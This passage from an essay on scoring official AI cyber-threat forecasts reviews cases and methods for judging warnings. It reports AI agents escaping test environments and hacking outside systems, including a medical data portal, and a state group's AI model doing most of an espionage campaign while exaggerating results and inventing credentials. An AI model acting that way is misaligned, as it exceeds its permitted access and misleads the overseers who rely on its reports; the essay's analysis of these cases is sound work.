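A lenient reader could count the Arup fraud. No public case meets the stricter test, so the verdict is that the event did not happen, though secret operations could change this. At the yardstick's midpoint of 30%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.09.

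The verdict would have been much harder to reach if the NCSC had written "before 2026", because of a case from early 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into company networks, stole passwords and wrote malware designed to avoid detection.

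### Skill as a barrier

The extortion case also seems to count against a different part of the 2024 assessment. The NCSC thought sophisticated uses of AI were "highly likely" to remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and resources. It expected that, over the two years to January 2026, AI would give novices no help with lateral movement inside a network and give even capable states only "minimal uplift".

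The analysts seem to have assumed that attackers would need to train their own models. Both the extortionist and a state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, instead used a commercial model from Anthropic, which had already paid for the training. Jackson and colleagues list lateral movement among the tasks that AI carried out for GTG-1002 in 2025.

This evidence points against the forecast but does not prove it wrong. A state group could already move through networks without AI, so AI may have saved labour rather than added ability, and the NCSC never said which it meant by "uplift". The forecast therefore has to be scored as undecidable. The NCSC did allow for such a result when it saw a "realistic possibility" that expertise and money would matter less, but it gave no date.

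### Fully automated advanced attacks

In May 2025 the NCSC judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". Six months later Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that GTG-1002, a group it assessed to be Chinese state-sponsored, had used the company's Claude model against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

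People still chose the targets and approved a handful of important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an active break-in. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or invented passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, which weakens the case for calling the campaign advanced, though organising them at such speed was new.

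OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report of December 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). No person directed these intrusions, so they were more fully automated than GTG-1002's, but a reader may doubt whether an accident is an "attack". The NCSC's next sentence says that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which suggests that it had deliberate operations in mind.

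Attackers have also begun to use AI agents routinely. Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, reported in mid-November that various groups were using "agentic intrusion frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in (*CTO at NCSC Summary*, 2026). He described them as fast and large in scale but said the weaknesses they found were "low sophistication and well understood". The frameworks are therefore not advanced, though they may be close to fully automated. Kobie reports that the British prime minister said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, but that does not establish whether the attack was fully automated or advanced.

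Jackson and colleagues collect AI companies' published definitions, which a scorer can use. Meta's framework describes the automated end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, for example with every security fix installed. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. These two definitions and a looser everyday meaning give a scorer three versions of the event.

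| Meaning of "fully automated" and "advanced" | GTG-1002, 2025 | Escaped agents, 2026 | AISI test, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: AI does most of the work in an attack with several stages | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Middle: AI does all the work against a network with good standard defences, and a laboratory test counts | No | Not shown | Yes, or nearly |
| Strict: an attacker gives one broad order, and AI alone devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended real target | No | No | No |

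The AISI test leaves doubt under the middle definition because of the lenient conditions described earlier. Even so, the evidence now favours the view that the event has happened under two of the three definitions, but not under the third, which is probably closest to what most readers of a threat assessment fear.

One confirmed attack that met the strict definition would prove this forecast wrong, but the forecast cannot be scored as correct until the period ends. A scorer who now chose the earliest end date, 1 January 2027, could be accused of picking the date that suited the agency.

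The forecast cannot be decided yet, but time without a qualifying attack should still change the estimate. Suppose the NCSC meant 30% for the whole 32 months to the end of 2027, with the risk spread evenly. About 19 months have passed, so someone who accepts the strict definition and knows of no attack should now give about 13% for the rest. But AI models improved so much during 2026 that the remaining months are probably riskier than the earlier ones, and the right figure may well be above the original 30%.

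### Less time to install security fixes

The NCSC's forecast that AI will "almost certainly" reduce the time between the disclosure of a weakness and its exploitation is supported by more data than most. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures the average time between the release of a fix and exploitation. Its paper *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) reports that this average fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 44 in 2020–2021, 32 in 2021–2022 and five in 2023. This is consistent with the NCSC's remark in May 2025 that the time had shrunk to "days".

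Those figures end before the forecast begins, but it will be hard to attribute any further fall to AI, because the average had already halved by 2022, when few attackers can have had useful help from language models. A forecaster who expected the trend to continue for its old reasons, such as better scanning tools and more professional criminals, would have made the same prediction.

For the period since, VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploited weaknesses, publishes a different measure, the share of these that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication. It was about 27% in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 29% in 2025. By this measure, attackers have become faster since 2024 but have barely changed since 2023. Because the share includes weaknesses that attackers found first, a rise might mean that they are discovering more unknown flaws, not that they react more quickly to published ones.

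The large number of new fixes in 2026 will distort these measures further. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to the speech by the NCSC's chief executive that Martin reported. If defenders use AI to find and publish thousands of minor flaws that nobody exploits, the share of published flaws that attackers exploit will fall, even if attackers exploit the serious ones within hours.

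Exploitation on or before publication became more common between 2024 and 2025, so by a lenient standard the event happened. A stricter test would need a single data series starting in May 2025 and a way to isolate AI's effect. Neither Mandiant's average nor VulnCheck's share provides these, so the forecast's outcome cannot be decided.

### The UK government's paper of 2023

Shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* (2023). Two of its judgements are specific enough to check at least roughly.

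One forecast was that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. This did not happen on either reading of the date. In GTG-1002, the closest public case, people still made the main decisions. Self-spreading computer worms automated a kind of hacking decades ago, but they don't count here because the paper was plainly about AI doing the work of a skilled person. The forecast would seem much less likely to hold if its deadline were a year later.

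The other judgement was that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. The NCSC similarly predicted in both its assessments that AI would improve existing techniques. So far the evidence supports these predictions. Constantin reports that most successful attacks on UK organisations in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords and social engineering. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. If old methods still dominated in that period, they presumably did in 2025 as well.

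On a lenient reading, this event happened. The forecast's success is less impressive than it sounds, because new kinds of attack are rare in any two-year period and almost any misuse of AI can be described as an old risk made worse. Password theft by an autonomous agent, for example, could be called a new threat or a very old one. A strict reader could not decide whether the claim was true without a list of existing risks drawn up in 2023.

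### The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic

Perhaps the most widely repeated forecast about AI and disinformation comes from *Facing reality?*, Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes. It said that experts estimated that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Journalists, companies and officials have quoted the figure ever since, usually attributing it to Europol.

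The estimate Europol cited traces back to a 2020 book on deepfakes by the writer Nina Schick. She was reporting the view of Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, which sells software for making synthetic video. Riparbelli thought that synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of all video within three to five years.

The forecast changed at each step. One executive became "experts", video became all online content, and a range of years became 2026. The estimate ended up under a police agency's logo, with no mention of the speaker's commercial interest. None of this made the estimate false, but a reader who knew its origin would have given it far less weight than a forecast by Europol's own analysts.

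The best available figures on the outcome concern new web pages. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), estimated that AI wrote about half of newly published articles. Ahrefs, which makes tools for search marketing, found in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025) that about three-quarters of the new pages it examined in April 2025 contained some AI text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Both firms used AI-detection software, which makes mistakes, and neither covered video or social media.

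A 90% share was never plausible if "content" means everything online, because the web already held decades of human writing and photographs. If it means new pages with any trace of AI, the true share may be high, but the 2025 figure was still well short of 90%. The share had not reached 90% by the start of 2026, and nothing suggests that it will by the end of the year. However, Europol wrote only that this "may" happen, so no outcome can contradict its forecast.

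### How long Anthropic's lead in cyber would last

In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated how soon other developers would match the cyber abilities of its Mythos model. Defenders can use such a forecast to judge how long they have to fix their systems before many more people have the same tools.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. This estimate seems to offer a check. If the lag applied exactly to a model from April 2026, an open-weight model would match it in October or November.

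Epoch AI's estimate measures how far open-weight models have typically lagged, but progress on a particular ability can be faster or slower, so the estimate cannot confirm that any model has matched Mythos. It also leaves out Anthropic's rivals with closed models, such as OpenAI and Google, and one of those could match Mythos months before any open-weight model does. For a company worried about criminals, the open-weight date matters more, because a closed developer can block accounts and monitor use.

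To resolve the forecast, a scorer would run Mythos and its rivals on the same cyber test under the same conditions and record when a rival first equalled Mythos's score. On a lenient reading, OpenAI's success in AISI's December test shows that at least one rival has reached a very high level. But that test did not show that the rival equalled Mythos as it stood in spring, so the forecast cannot be decided.

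### Help for novices in biology

A scorer can check the warnings about biology that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in 2025, described earlier, by asking whether the models of that time made novices more capable. The absence of an attack proves little, because the warnings did not forecast one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

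This is some of the best evidence on any forecast in this area, because a randomised comparison can isolate the effect of AI, which incident counts cannot. But it is less conclusive than the headline result suggests. Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting AI help that doubled the completion rate.

The other results are weak evidence of some benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (a large improvement).

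The evidence does not settle whether the models of mid-2025 gave the help that the companies feared. On a strict reading, nobody has shown such help, though the pooled estimate and the higher scores on four tasks could support a more lenient reading. The trial does make very large effects on ordinary novices less likely. It also suggests that written tests of a model's knowledge, which companies use because they are quick, may overstate what a beginner can do in the laboratory.

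In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for novel ones. The September precaution does not show that the earlier warning was right, because Anthropic applied its own threshold and did not observe an outcome. The trial that found little effect in 2025 cannot show that the precaution was unnecessary, because both models are more than a year newer than those in the trial and much more capable.

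### The verdicts side by side

| Forecast | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks by January 2026 | Not shown | Happened | Cannot be decided |
| NCSC, 2024: advanced uses before 2025 ("unlikely") | Did not happen | Arguable | Did not happen |
| NCSC, 2024: AI gives little or no help with lateral movement | No measure of "uplift" | Cases point against it | Cannot be decided |
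| NCSC, 2025: fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 ("unlikely") | Not so far | Happened | Cannot be decided yet |
| NCSC, 2025: AI shortens the time to exploitation | Cause not shown | Happened | Cannot be decided |
| UK government, 2023: AI fully automates hacking by 2025 ("unlikely") | Did not happen | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| UK government, 2023: AI amplifies old risks more than it creates new ones | No list of old risks | Happened | Cannot be decided |
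| Europol, 2022: 90% of online content synthetic by 2026 | Did not happen | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| Anthropic, 2026: others match Mythos in cyber | No common test | Arguable | Cannot be decided |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025: models give novices meaningful help in biology | Not shown | Arguable | Cannot be decided |

Three of the ten forecasts have a clear verdict, and none of the three events happened. This is no sign that the forecasters exaggerated, since they had called two of the events unlikely. Three results are also far too few to judge anyone's calibration. Even if those two events had each had a 60% chance, neither would have happened about one time in six, assuming they were independent. In fact they are so closely related that they provide little more evidence than one would.

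Recurring errors are more informative than the score. The most common obstacle to checking a forecast is showing that AI caused the outcome. There are some published figures for attacks, impact and speed of exploitation, but only the biology trial compared people who had AI with people who did not, and it was too small to detect a moderate effect.

Official forecasters also seem to have overestimated how long a lack of skill and training data would hold attackers back. The British agencies were right about 2024, but by late 2025 commercial models had given both a novice criminal and a state group abilities that the NCSC had expected to remain scarce. The two "unlikely" forecasts that have been judged so far were correct by a margin of months.

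The errors about quantity, by contrast, were mostly overestimates. Synthetic content did not reach 90%, and reports to the ICO stayed below their 2023 level for two years after the NCSC's warning, before rising to a record in 2026. This may be because AI changed how a few attackers worked before it changed the number of attacks. With so few cases this is a guess, but a scorer could test it on the forecasts that fall due in 2027 and 2028 by recording the first confirmed case and the change in the total separately.

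## Outcomes that are hidden, prevented or rare

An agency whose warnings score badly may object that the scoring was unfair because companies heeded the warning and stopped the attack, or because the attack happened and nobody noticed. It may also object that if it gave a catastrophe a 1% chance, a year without one is almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right. These objections are sometimes right, but an agency could also use them to explain away any failure, so a scorer needs to know how far each one is justified.

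### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Grabo, a US Defense Department warning analyst for 30 years, wrote in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that successful warnings attract little notice because it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an agency had held usable information about the attacks, they would not have happened, and a forecast of them would have looked wrong.

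A forecast is self-defeating if it makes its own event less likely, but it can still be accurate. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance if the agency says 0%, and every ten points of stated probability prompt precautions that cut the true chance by six points. If the agency says 40%, the chance falls to 16%, and if it says 10%, the chance is 34%. Only a forecast of 25% matches the chance that results from it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point. A reader commenting on the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that at least one fixed point exists whenever the true probability changes smoothly with the stated one.

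Precautions taken in response to a forecast weaken the Brier score, which normally rewards honesty. In the example, the agency would get its best (lowest) expected score, 0.177, by saying 32%, when the true chance would then be 21%. The honest forecast of 25% would score 0.188. Exaggerating frightens people into taking more precautions, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that normally rewards honesty can fail in this way. For yes-or-no events, they can design scores that keep the exaggeration as small as desired if the forecast has limited influence, but this is impossible for forecasts with more than two outcomes. Few agencies would exaggerate for the sake of a score, and one forecast probably affects national defences much less than in this example.

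A warning can also help cause the event it predicts. In another example from the same study, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all turn out to be accurate, but a run would be least likely after the first. A cyber agency that describes a promising new attack in detail similarly risks helping to cause it.

The wording of a forecast determines how far prevention can excuse its failure. The NCSC's forecast about AI-powered ransomware and critical infrastructure would be correct if there were just one attack by 2028, even an unsuccessful one. Martin reports that the government has also tested advanced AI systems on its own live networks, where they found hundreds of possible security problems. Fixing these should stop some break-ins, but it is very unlikely to stop every criminal from trying.

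Three remedies are available, and each gives something up.

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast attempts instead of successes | Better defences no longer make the forecast fail | Blocked attempts are hard to count, and good defences may deter them |
| Make the forecast conditional on a stated level of defence | Separates the threat from the response | Someone has to measure the level of defence |
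| Withhold the forecast until it is due | The public cannot react to it | It warns nobody, and officials who have read it can still react |

Conditional forecasts suit public warnings best. As the essay on catastrophic risks argues, they let an expert say that disaster is likely if nobody acts and unlikely if people do, without choosing between alarming the public and being accurate. But the agency has to define the condition. In 2025 the NCSC wrote about the effects of "insufficient cyber security" without saying how much would be sufficient. It could have defined this by the share of infrastructure operators that install critical fixes within 14 days.

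Readers can misinterpret a conditional forecast even when its condition is well defined. Operators who expect an attack probably install fixes sooner, so attacks may be more common where defences are better. A scorer can check the forecast for each level of defence, but the difference between those forecasts does not show how much the defences helped.

Forecasts of attempted attacks work best where defenders already keep logs, as they do for blocked phishing emails. They work badly if the scorer has to decide whether each automated scan of a network counts as an attempt. Withholding forecasts is useful mainly for testing analysts. An agency could publish its advice immediately and withhold only the probability, though the advice alone may change the outcome.

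An agency that claims its warning worked should be able to show that organisations that followed its advice suffered less harm than similar ones that did not. This evidence is imperfect, because well-run organisations are more likely to follow advice and would probably have done better anyway. If the agency has no such evidence, the scorer should record that the event did not happen and print the agency's explanation beside the score.

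### Attacks that nobody sees

A forecast of more AI-assisted attacks involves four separate facts: how many attacks occur, how many of them defenders detect, who or what investigators hold responsible, and how much difference AI made. Published counts combine the first three and usually don't measure the fourth. In the invented example below, the attackers do the same thing in both years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
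|---|---|---|
| Attacks that occur | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that defenders detect | 30% | 50% |
| Attacks detected | 300 | 500 |
| Detected attacks that used AI (one in five) | 60 | 100 |
| Share of these in which investigators recognise AI | 25% | 80% |
| Attacks recorded as AI-assisted | 15 | 80 |

Better detection alone raises the number of known attacks by two-thirds. Because investigators have also learned to recognise AI, the number of recorded AI-assisted attacks rises more than fivefold. An agency that had predicted a sharp rise would seem to have been right.

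A correct forecast that attacks will increase can look wrong if defenders detect a smaller share of them. In 2024 the NCSC noted that generative AI removes the spelling and grammar mistakes that often give phishing away. If attacks increase from 1,000 to 1,500 while the share detected falls from 30% to 20%, defenders still count 300.

Scorers can partly correct for unrecorded attacks if two organisations record attacks independently. Suppose a government agency knows of 300 attacks and an insurer knows of 200, including 60 that the agency also knows of. The agency has found 30% of the insurer's attacks. If it has also found 30% of all attacks, there were about 1,000. In the second year, the agency knows of 500 attacks and the insurer again knows of 200, with 100 on both lists. The estimate is still 1,000, even though the agency's count has risen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate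 the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if some attacks are so conspicuous that both organisations notice them, which is probably common with ransomware and rare with espionage.

Researchers can also run the same decoy computers with the same monitoring each year, so that better detection cannot explain a rise in attacks on them. But decoys mostly attract attackers who will take any target, and a state that wants to get into a particular water company will ignore them.

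Attribution adds further uncertainty. Computer Weekly reported that investigators could trace three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. If the remaining quarter includes attacks that nobody could trace, the true share could be between 75% and 100%. A later rise from 75% to 85% might then mean only that investigators had traced more of the attacks.

AI's role in an attack is the hardest part to see. A criminal who writes a phishing email with a chatbot leaves no trace of the chatbot on the victim's network. The company that runs the chatbot may have a record, and Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign through such records, but no company sees what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Counts of AI-assisted attacks are therefore usually minimums, and the number of attacks they miss may change from year to year.

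Even a complete count of attacks that used AI would not show how many of them would have happened without it. Better records can overcome much of the objection about hidden attacks for forecasts of how often attackers will use AI. The objection still mostly applies to forecasts of how much AI will increase the total number of attacks, unless someone finds a comparison as good as the one in the biology trial.

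### Catastrophes too rare to score

Suppose an agency gives an AI-enabled catastrophe a 1% chance each year. If it is right and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The agency would expect that outcome, so it barely tests the forecast, though it would count heavily against a forecast that gave a much higher probability.

| Stated chance per year | Chance of ten quiet years |
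|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the reader should favour the lower forecast by only 52% to 48%. Rejecting the 1% forecast at the usual 5% significance level would take about 298 such years, and the technology will change in that time. A catastrophe within the first ten years would favour the higher forecast by nearly ten to one, but it would then be too late to act on the warning.

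Forecasts of rare events can be scored by pooling them. If an agency gives each of 30 unrelated disasters a 1% chance per year, it should expect about three of them in ten years, and the chance of none is only 5%. A decade without any would be good evidence that the agency overestimates the risks. But it might overestimate the risk of floods and not of AI, and the calculation doesn't hold for catastrophes that all depend on the same AI models, because they are related.

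Another response is to forecast more frequent events that would come before the catastrophe. Military analysts have done this since the late 1940s. Grabo describes how, after crises such as the Berlin blockade, they began to list activities that might precede an attack and watch for them. She stresses that an indication is only a symptom or suggestion of what may happen. Armies sometimes complete their most visible deployments well before they are ready to fight, and governments postpone attacks for political reasons.

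An agency might predict that an attack run largely by AI will shut down a single utility for several days. Suppose it gives this a 20% chance each year and thinks that one such attack in 20 would grow into a national catastrophe, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1% a year. The 20% can be tested over ten years, because if it is right, there is only an 11% chance of no such attack in that time. But it also implies only about two attacks in those ten years, too few to test the one-in-20 estimate. If the true figure were one in 200, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 0.1%, and if it were one in two, it would be 10%. The record of smaller attacks would probably look the same in all three cases.

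Grabo's analysts could learn from past wars how armies prepare. Nobody has seen an AI-enabled catastrophe, so the list of steps leading to one is a guess, and a real catastrophe might not follow them. Nearer indicators can show whether an agency understands how the threat is developing, but not whether a 1% forecast of catastrophe was right. An agency with a good record of forecasting small attacks should not present that record as proof of the 1% figure.

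### When a small chance justifies a warning

A warning can be worth acting on even if the event will probably not happen. Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss that protection would avoid, and p the probability of the event. Someone who protects pays C, whatever happens. Someone who does not protect loses L with probability p, which costs pL on average. Protection is therefore the better choice if C is less than pL, or

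p > C / L

If protection costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/20, or 5%. Suppose a company receives 100 warnings of separate attacks, each with an 8% chance of happening. Protecting itself every time costs 100, and ignoring the warnings costs about 8 × 20, or 160. The company should act on every warning, even though about 92 of the 100 attacks will never happen. There is a 43% chance that none of the first ten will happen.

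*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's call costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his calls could be false alarms. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf on the first day and conclude that the boy is an alarmist, although he had told them there probably wasn't a wolf.

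The loss in the formula, L, is only the part that protection would avoid. If a security fix prevents half of a loss of 20, L is 10 and the threshold doubles to 10%. Readers of the same warning can have different thresholds. If the avoidable loss is 20, a bank that can install a fix overnight at a cost of 1 should act at 5%, while a hospital that would have to close a clinic, at a cost of 5, should wait for 25%. An agency that issues a warning without a probability in effect chooses one threshold for both, while stating the probability lets each use its own. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which people made better decisions with probabilities than with single best guesses, though their decisions were still not optimal.

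By this rule, a modest probability could justify a good deal of preparation, so Horne's November warning of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents was not premature merely because exploitation had not yet increased. But the warning gave no numerical probability that listeners could compare with their own thresholds.

A justified warning can still get a poor score. Grabo thought that if intelligence officers had given a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor even a 10% chance in early December 1941, the US Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet. If the attack had gone ahead anyway, that forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.81. A forecast of 0% would have scored 1, which is worse, but the difference is small given what the warning might have saved.

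*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) criticises the common idea that analysts should improve their "batting average", the share of their predictions that prove correct, because this goal discourages them from studying unlikely but grave events. It recommends that analysts state probability and consequences separately. A phrase such as "serious risk" could mean a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster, which call for different preparations.

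### False alarms and trust

The cost-loss rule assumes that people keep responding to warnings. According to Grabo, French and Dutch forces stopped responding in the spring of 1940. Hitler had repeatedly postponed his attack in the west, often at the last minute, so a series of warnings that were correct when issued looked false. When he attacked on 10 May, neither country had alerted its forces. Nautilus describes a smaller case in the American town of Carnation, where false evacuation sirens have sounded so often that one resident says she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

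Roulston and Smith calculate how such distrust changes the best threshold for issuing a warning. They assume the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn, so half obey if warnings start at 50%. If the forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the best threshold for a cost of 1 and a loss of 20 rises from 5% to about 58%. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

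That result does not justify silence about AI threats. Roulston and Smith say that little is known about how false alarms affect real users, and their other calculations give a different result for rare events. If confident forecasts are uncommon and users are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the warning threshold reduces the total cost by less than 5%. Forecasters are rarely confident enough to warn in such cases, so waiting until they are reduces the cost little.

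Explaining false alarms may work better than avoiding them. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, although frequent false alarms weaken the response over time. An agency that gave an attack an 8% chance can explain a month without one more easily than an agency that said an attack was coming.

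### Blame for misses and blame for false alarms

Agencies also adjust their warnings to avoid blame, in a cycle Tetlock and Mellers call "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for missing an attack warns more readily, which produces false alarms. Critics then blame it for those, and it becomes more reluctant to warn until it misses something again. Tetlock and Mellers note that critics faulted US intelligence for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of September 2001, and then for connecting too much of it when judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

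Changing the threshold does not make an agency better at telling real threats from false ones. Suppose ten attacks occur in 100 weeks. An agency that wants to avoid misses warns of nine of them and gives 40 false alarms, while an equally skilled agency that wants to avoid false alarms warns of four and gives five. The table shows the total cost if everyone protects themselves after each warning, at a cost of 1 per warning.

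| | Cost of protection | Missed attacks | Total if each miss costs 20 | Total if each miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears misses | 49 | 1 | 69 | 54 |
| Fears false alarms | 9 | 6 | 129 | 39 |

The agency with 40 false alarms serves the public better if the loss is the larger one, and the agency that warns less often does if the loss is the smaller one. The number of false alarms is therefore not enough to judge whether an agency warns too much. Better analysis could reduce both false alarms and missed threats, but an agency criticized for its latest mistake has more reason to move its warning threshold than to improve its analysis.

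Fear of blame seems more likely to make agencies overwarn about cyber threats than underwarn. The NCSC will face an inquiry if it fails to warn of an attack that shuts down hospitals, but when it warns of an attack that never comes, companies pay for the extra security work. AI companies that rate their own models have commercial reasons both to overwarn and to underwarn.

British assessments of Iraq show how caution can turn into exaggeration. An official review led by Lord Butler examined the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's most senior intelligence assessments. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* records that Butler found signs that in the late 1990s the committee had estimated Iraq's capabilities on an "over-cautious or worst case basis" without always saying so. Butler linked this to suspicions strengthened by Iraq's concealment, so fear of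 blame was not the only possible cause. Ministers then simplified the assessments further. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) found that the government's public statements from late 2001 onwards conveyed more certainty than the committee's assessments.

A worst case is useful if the agency labels it as one and gives its probability. Grabo warned that analysts who always presented the worst interpretation would lose all credibility, but she also thought some dangers call for action even at a low probability. A third way for agencies to avoid blame is to write warnings that no outcome can contradict. Tetlock and Mellers consider this a rational response to critics who punish every error, and this practice would help explain why so few official forecasts can be scored. Mandel and Barnes suggest that an objective record of accuracy might ease the pressure, because an agency could answer criticism of one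 miss with its results on hundreds of forecasts.

Sometimes the forecast is right and the response is at fault. The Cipher Brief says that before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US intelligence identified the likely invasion and its timing, and the CIA's director went to Moscow to deliver the warning, but that the policy response still did not match the warning's urgency. Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major warning failures come mainly from leaders' psychology rather than from analysts overlooking evidence. Leaders who wait for certainty act only when the probability is close to 100%, a threshold the cost-loss rule supports only when protection costs almost as much as the disaster. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* argues that military planners should act on ambiguous warnings for this reason, and describes two historical cases in which relying on clear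 ones had catastrophic results. A scorer should therefore judge the probability, the decision to warn and the response separately.

Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies keep their probabilities neutral and let elected officials decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Officials may not want to decide this, because few politicians would admit to accepting any risk of missing a radiological attack on a city. But zero tolerance for misses would mean unlimited false alarms. The officials' weighting should affect when the agency issues a warning, but not the probability the analyst writes. If scorers multiply the Brier penalty for misses by 19, an analyst who believes an attack has a 5% chance will get the best expected score by writing 50%.

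## Writing a warning that can be checked

An agency can make a warning checkable by adding about ten lines to the sentence it already planned to publish. The format proposed below combines what ODNI and PHIA already require of analysts with details that writers of forecasting contest questions routinely include.

| Field | What the author writes |
|---|---|
| Event | One sentence describing something that a stranger could recognise |
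| Threshold | The smallest case that counts, and the near misses that don't |
| Population | Whose systems, or which people, the event must involve |
| Dates | The first and last day on which the event can happen, and the day of the verdict |
| Probability | A number beside the word, as in "highly likely (85%)" |
| Analytic confidence | High, moderate or low, with its basis, in a separate sentence |
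| Assumptions | A test for whether each has failed, and what then happens to the forecast |
| Resolution source | Who decides, on what evidence, and who decides if that source fails |
| Indicators | Observations that would move the estimate, and by how much |
| Next update | A date |

The verdict needs a date after the period ends, because investigators may take months to work out what happened in an attack on the last day.

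ODNI tells analysts to state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the evidence. In this format, the author also states what happens to the forecast if the assumption fails. The author can let the forecast stand, void it, or replace its probability with another one printed in advance. Replacing the probability is usually best, because voiding forecasts can remove the cases that the agency got wrong.

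ODNI also asks for indicators that would change a judgement. Stating beforehand how much each indicator would change the estimate exposes a common inconsistency. Suppose an agency estimates a 65% chance that a threat will occur, and would raise that to 70% if an open-weight AI model reached some level of hacking ability by next summer. If it sees a 70% chance of that happening, it must also lower its estimate to about 53% if no model gets there, because today's estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later ones (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 53% ≈ 65%). If an agency can think only of news that would raise its estimate, the estimate is too low and the agency should raise it now.

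Readers can interpret an agency's silence more easily if its warning gives the date of the next update. Under ICD 203, analysts must say whether a major judgement is consistent with their earlier ones or changes them. If an agency promises an update in May and then writes "unchanged at 65%", readers know its estimate still stands, but if it publishes nothing, it may have changed its mind or forgotten the forecast.

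Ten fields for every sentence would make an assessment unreadable. The author can keep the event, date and probability in the main text and move the rest to an annex. Filling in all ten fields is worth it mainly for judgements that will guide readers' spending.

### The ransomware forecast, step by step

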